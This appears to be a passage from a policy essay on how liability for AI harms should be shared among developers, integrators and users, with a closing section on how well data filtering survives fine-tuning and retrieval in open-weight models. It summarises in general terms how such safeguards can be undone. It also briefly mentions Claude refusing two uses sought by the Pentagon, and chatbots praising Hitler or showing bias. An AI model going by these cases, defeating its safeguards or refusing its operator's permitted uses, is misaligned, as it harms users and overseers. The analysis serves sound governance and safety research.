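The simplest theory is that whoever chose the configuration is responsible. A company that configures a model to rank job applicants, or to pose as a teenager's girlfriend, knows what the product is for, usually profits from it and could have decided otherwise. The developer may know none of this. The theory explains why the hiring firm becomes a provider, why the port operator is responsible for its enthusiasm scores, and why a Shanghai company that builds a public chatbot on R1 1776 is responsible for what the chatbot tells users about Tiananmen.

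People can set the same AI model to follow opposite rules. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) points out that the same behaviour can count as "rogue" under one policy and be permitted under another, since a model goes rogue only by breaking a rule that people set. If so, it seems natural to begin with whoever set the rule when asking who is responsible.

Singhal, however, wants to trace responsibility further back, to the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers and wrote its guiding principles. A flaw from any of these sources can reach every product built on the model. If a supplier's model marks down women's CVs, a firm that wrote a fair template gets the same bias as a firm that wrote a careless one. Neither firm chose the bias, so we would blame the wrong company if we considered only the last choice made.

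Counting the earlier choices fixes that mistake but creates another problem, because thousands of people made choices that shaped the model. Singhal would hold people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which is a sensible standard but depends on much more than who chose what.

The theory fits two other cases in the table poorly. It would make the hobbyists who wrote characters for Character A.I. responsible, rather than the company that ran the app. In the other case, the Pentagon chose how to use Claude, but Anthropic had to answer for refusing two of those uses.

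### Whoever controls each layer

A second approach divides responsibility by layer, so that each party is responsible for what it can change. An integrator that switches off an image filter is responsible for the missing filter, and the developer is responsible for what the weights contain. This approach best accounts for the two ways of supplying Claude. When Anthropic's model runs on a closed military network, the Pentagon has nearly all the control over its use, so it should have nearly all the responsibility for that use.

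Control isn't enough without knowledge, though. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how supply chains separate the two. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Users know their own plans but may never hear about the failures, sometimes because a supplier treats the information as confidential. The companies in between, which adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

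Reed and colleagues would therefore keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, primarily responsible. They would also give its suppliers duties that reflect each one's knowledge, control, "preventive capacity" and contribution to the risk. For the hiring tool, the supplier would have to disclose a known bias and the firm would have to test for it. The AI Act's written agreements between the two are meant to achieve much the same result.

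Some harms come from two layers together, the instructions and the model's weights. Grok's praise of Hitler appears to be one example, and xAI controlled both layers. If an integrator had added the same instructions to another company's model, the integrator and the company could each have shown that their own layer was harmless in other combinations. Dividing the blame by layer would then leave nobody responsible for the harm.

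A developer's control also changes over time, as Meta's did when it published Llama's weights. The theory therefore has to cover the decision to give up control and what the developer could have done before then.

### When nobody sees the whole chain

Some researchers start from the opposite observation, that nobody fully controls a long supply chain because nobody can see all of it. They call the limit of what each organisation can see its "accountability horizon". Neumann and colleagues apply the idea to the hidden prompts that companies along the chain add. Researchers' view of the chain is also incomplete. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that they have done relatively little to document which organisations actually supply one another.

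The engineers who do the work also tend to place responsibility elsewhere. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers generally recognised that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job, almost always someone at another point in the chain. One, who had built translation demonstrations from existing components, expected the next engineer to know about bias and believed the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Another compared himself to someone who sells a pipe-making machine that the buyer then uses to make gun barrels.

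*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. Companies keep few shared records, so it is hard to find where a failure began or who could repair it, and each company can plausibly blame another.

This is a good argument for joint liability and for requiring companies to share information, but a weaker excuse for the companies themselves. Widder and Nafus trace much of the engineers' attitude to modular design, which divides software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Companies chose that arrangement because it is efficient. The translation engineer could have tested the components for bias or picked different ones, and a company shouldn't benefit from not asking its supplier a question it could have asked.

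The theory also explains only some of the cases. It fits the case of the teenager in Lyon, whose companion app passed through three companies, but not the Grok case, where xAI controlled every stage. It doesn't fit the Claude case either, because Anthropic and the Pentagon both knew which two uses were in dispute and disagreed about who had the authority to forbid them.

### A scheme based on layers of intention

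Hilbert combines parts of these theories in a scheme that a court could apply. It is based on the observation that a machine learning system always starts with a goal someone chose, and that other people then add their own intentions. Hilbert sorts these into five layers, and the table shows how they apply to the hiring tool.

| Layer | What people decide | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training should reward | The model's developer |
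| 1. Training and alignment | Which data, examples and corrections to use | The model's developer |
| 2. Deployment | Prompts, safeguards and audience | The firm that wrote the template |
| 3. Use | The particular request | The recruiter |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The firm and the recruiter |

For each layer, the court then asks whether the conduct was intentional and how specific the intention was. It also asks whether the conduct caused the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility follows.

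Suppose the firm used its template to instruct the model to prefer applicants with unbroken employment, and the tool rejects many parents who took time off to raise children. The firm intended something very close to excluding parents, even though that wasn't its aim. The developer intended only to make a model that gives a wide range of answers. Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If removing the instruction stops the rejections, the firm bears most of the responsibility. A recruiter who noticed the pattern and kept using the tool is also partly responsible.

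If the template had been neutral and the model had learned from its training data to mark down career breaks, the developer's share of responsibility would grow, especially if it had known about the tendency and told nobody. The firm would still be responsible for failing to run a test that would have revealed the problem. The scheme handles both versions of the case well, and it would have given the court in Garcia's case an orderly way to compare Character Technologies with Google.

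Hilbert's scheme has no separate place for a company that modifies another developer's model. It lists the AI developer as the only party at the training layer, but Perplexity changed R1's training without having developed the model. A court could easily add another row. The scheme is less useful when the parties disagree about what a model ought to do. The Pentagon's dispute over Claude was about who was allowed to set one of the layers. No answer from Claude had harmed the Pentagon's analysts in a way that a court could trace back through them.

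Hilbert also relies heavily on warnings, arguing that an adequate one could shift responsibility for an open model from the developer to the people who deploy and use it. The EU's stricter rule on warnings seems better for companion apps, because a warning to the integrator doesn't protect a teenager who never reads it.

When nobody can prove each party's share of responsibility, Hilbert suggests borrowing from other fields. Under the American law on polluted sites, each contributor is liable for its share and has to prove it if it owes less. The United States also taxes every dose of vaccine to finance a compensation fund, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. A fund for AI injuries would compensate victims without making them argue over shares. But if every company paid the same rate, careless companies would have little incentive to become more careful.

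### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply pay for it, which gives that party a reason to act. The economist Steven Shavell later examined when liability works less well than regulation, such as when those who cause harm can't afford to pay for it or their victims are unlikely to sue. Rejected job applicants rarely learn the reason, which helps explain why the AI Act makes companies test hiring tools in advance instead of relying on claims for compensation.

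Suppose 200 integrators build products on the same model, and each product has an expected harm of €30,000, or €6 million in all. The developer can spend €1 million on a safeguard that prevents 60% of the total harm. Alternatively, each integrator can spend €20,000 on its own safeguard, which prevents 90% of the harm from its product.

| Who adds a safeguard | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total cost |
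|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €6 million | €6 million |
| The developer | €1 million | €2.4 million | €3.4 million |
| Every integrator | €4 million | €0.6 million | €4.6 million |
| The developer and every integrator | €5 million | €0.24 million | €5.24 million |

The last row assumes that the integrators' safeguards stop 90% of whatever gets past the developer's.

The developer can prevent the harm most cheaply because it does the work once instead of 200 times, although its safeguard is less effective. Choosing the developer saves €3 million on safeguards but allows €1.8 million more harm. A legislature might reasonably reject that exchange if the harm were injuries to children, because companies would keep the savings while people who had no say would bear the losses.

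The result also depends on what integrators do with the developer's safeguard. If *p* is the proportion of harm that it still prevents after they have reconfigured the model, the total cost in millions of euros is:

1 + 6 × (1 − *p*) = 7 − 6*p*

This is less than the integrators' €4.6 million only if *p* is more than 0.4, so the developer is the cheaper choice only while its safeguard prevents more than 40% of the harm in its customers' products. If each integrator either leaves the safeguard alone or disables it completely, the developer stops being the cheaper choice once 67 of the 200 disable it. The developer can't find out whether that has happened by testing its own default configuration.

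Real products also differ in how dangerous they are. If 20 of the 200 were companion apps with an expected harm of €210,000 each, and the other 180 were products such as recipe assistants with an expected harm of €10,000 each, the total expected harm would still be €6 million. If only the companion apps added the €20,000 safeguard, the total cost would fall to €2.62 million, well below the cost of relying on the developer alone. If the developer then added its own safeguard, the total cost would fall to about €2.29 million.

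This is the best economic argument for the AI Act's purpose test. A list of high-risk uses is a rough way to find the 20 products where extra precautions are worth the money, and it can work alongside lighter duties for developers. The theory also explains the EU's ban on sexual images, because a provider can filter requests far more cheaply than the police can pursue thousands of users.

Courts make a less precise version of this calculation when they decide whether a company was negligent. Blycha and colleagues note that courts weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. They add that a company has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. If a developer knew that customers often write a certain sort of prompt, it can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted one customer's particular prompt.

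Somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can add it up, and in several of the cases that was the whole dispute. China's regulators would count a frank answer about Tiananmen as harm, while Perplexity retrained R1 because the model would not give one, so they would disagree about whether a filter that blocks the answer prevents harm or causes it. Anthropic and the Pentagon had the same kind of disagreement about refusing a lawful request. Knowing who can most easily prevent harm doesn't help until someone has chosen between the two doctrines.

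The theory is also of little help in the Llama case. Even if everyone agreed that the Chinese army's use was harmful, the army's researchers could have prevented it most easily, by stopping, and no American court can give them a reason to stop. Meta could have acted only before it released the weights.

### Making safeguards last in published weights

Later training can weaken the safeguards in any weights that people can download. For an open-weight model, *p* may therefore keep falling after release, and the developer can't restore it in other people's copies. Since 2025, researchers have looked for safeguards that last longer, mostly by keeping a model from learning dangerous material.

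In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on biology that could be misused. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and in one version a small classifier checked some of the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the researchers had removed, about 300 million tokens in all. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

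Integrators may care more about another experiment. The researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects did not improve. But a safeguard the researchers had added to another model after training quickly stopped working, even though nothing in the new text concerned dangerous biology. An integrator that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could accidentally disable a safeguard of this kind. Unless the developer had warned it, the integrator would then be responsible for a change it didn't know it had made.

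Filtering can also fail without any retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. An integrator that connects such a model to a search tool or a store of documents can thus restore the information the developer removed. The developer has done its part then, and the integrator should control what the tool retrieves.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering more durable. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much further training each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model needed more than 20 times as much as a model with filtering alone,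 and their smallest about three times as much. The largest also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

The absolute amount was still small, about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training text. If the same proportion held for larger models, someone could undo the safeguard with about 1/3,000 of the computation that would make them the provider of a new model under the European Commission's guidelines.

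*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. The filtering was moderately effective, but people with modest computing resources and the relevant data could reverse it. Maiwald and colleagues think it could also be reversed in the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this would take little computation, but expect collecting good enough data to be harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but advises developers to combine it with others.

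O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as being abusive. Most of the harms in the seven cases come from propensities. A model doesn't need rare facts to praise Hitler, as Grok did, or to tell a child that it loves him. Developers can't yet give a downloadable model lasting protection against such behaviour, so the integrator has to test for it in the finished product. An image model's ability to draw realistic naked bodies may be closer to knowledge, because a developer can leave nude photographs out of the training data. Only the developer can do this, and only before publishing the weights, so it has little excuse for leaving the problem to whoever downloads them.
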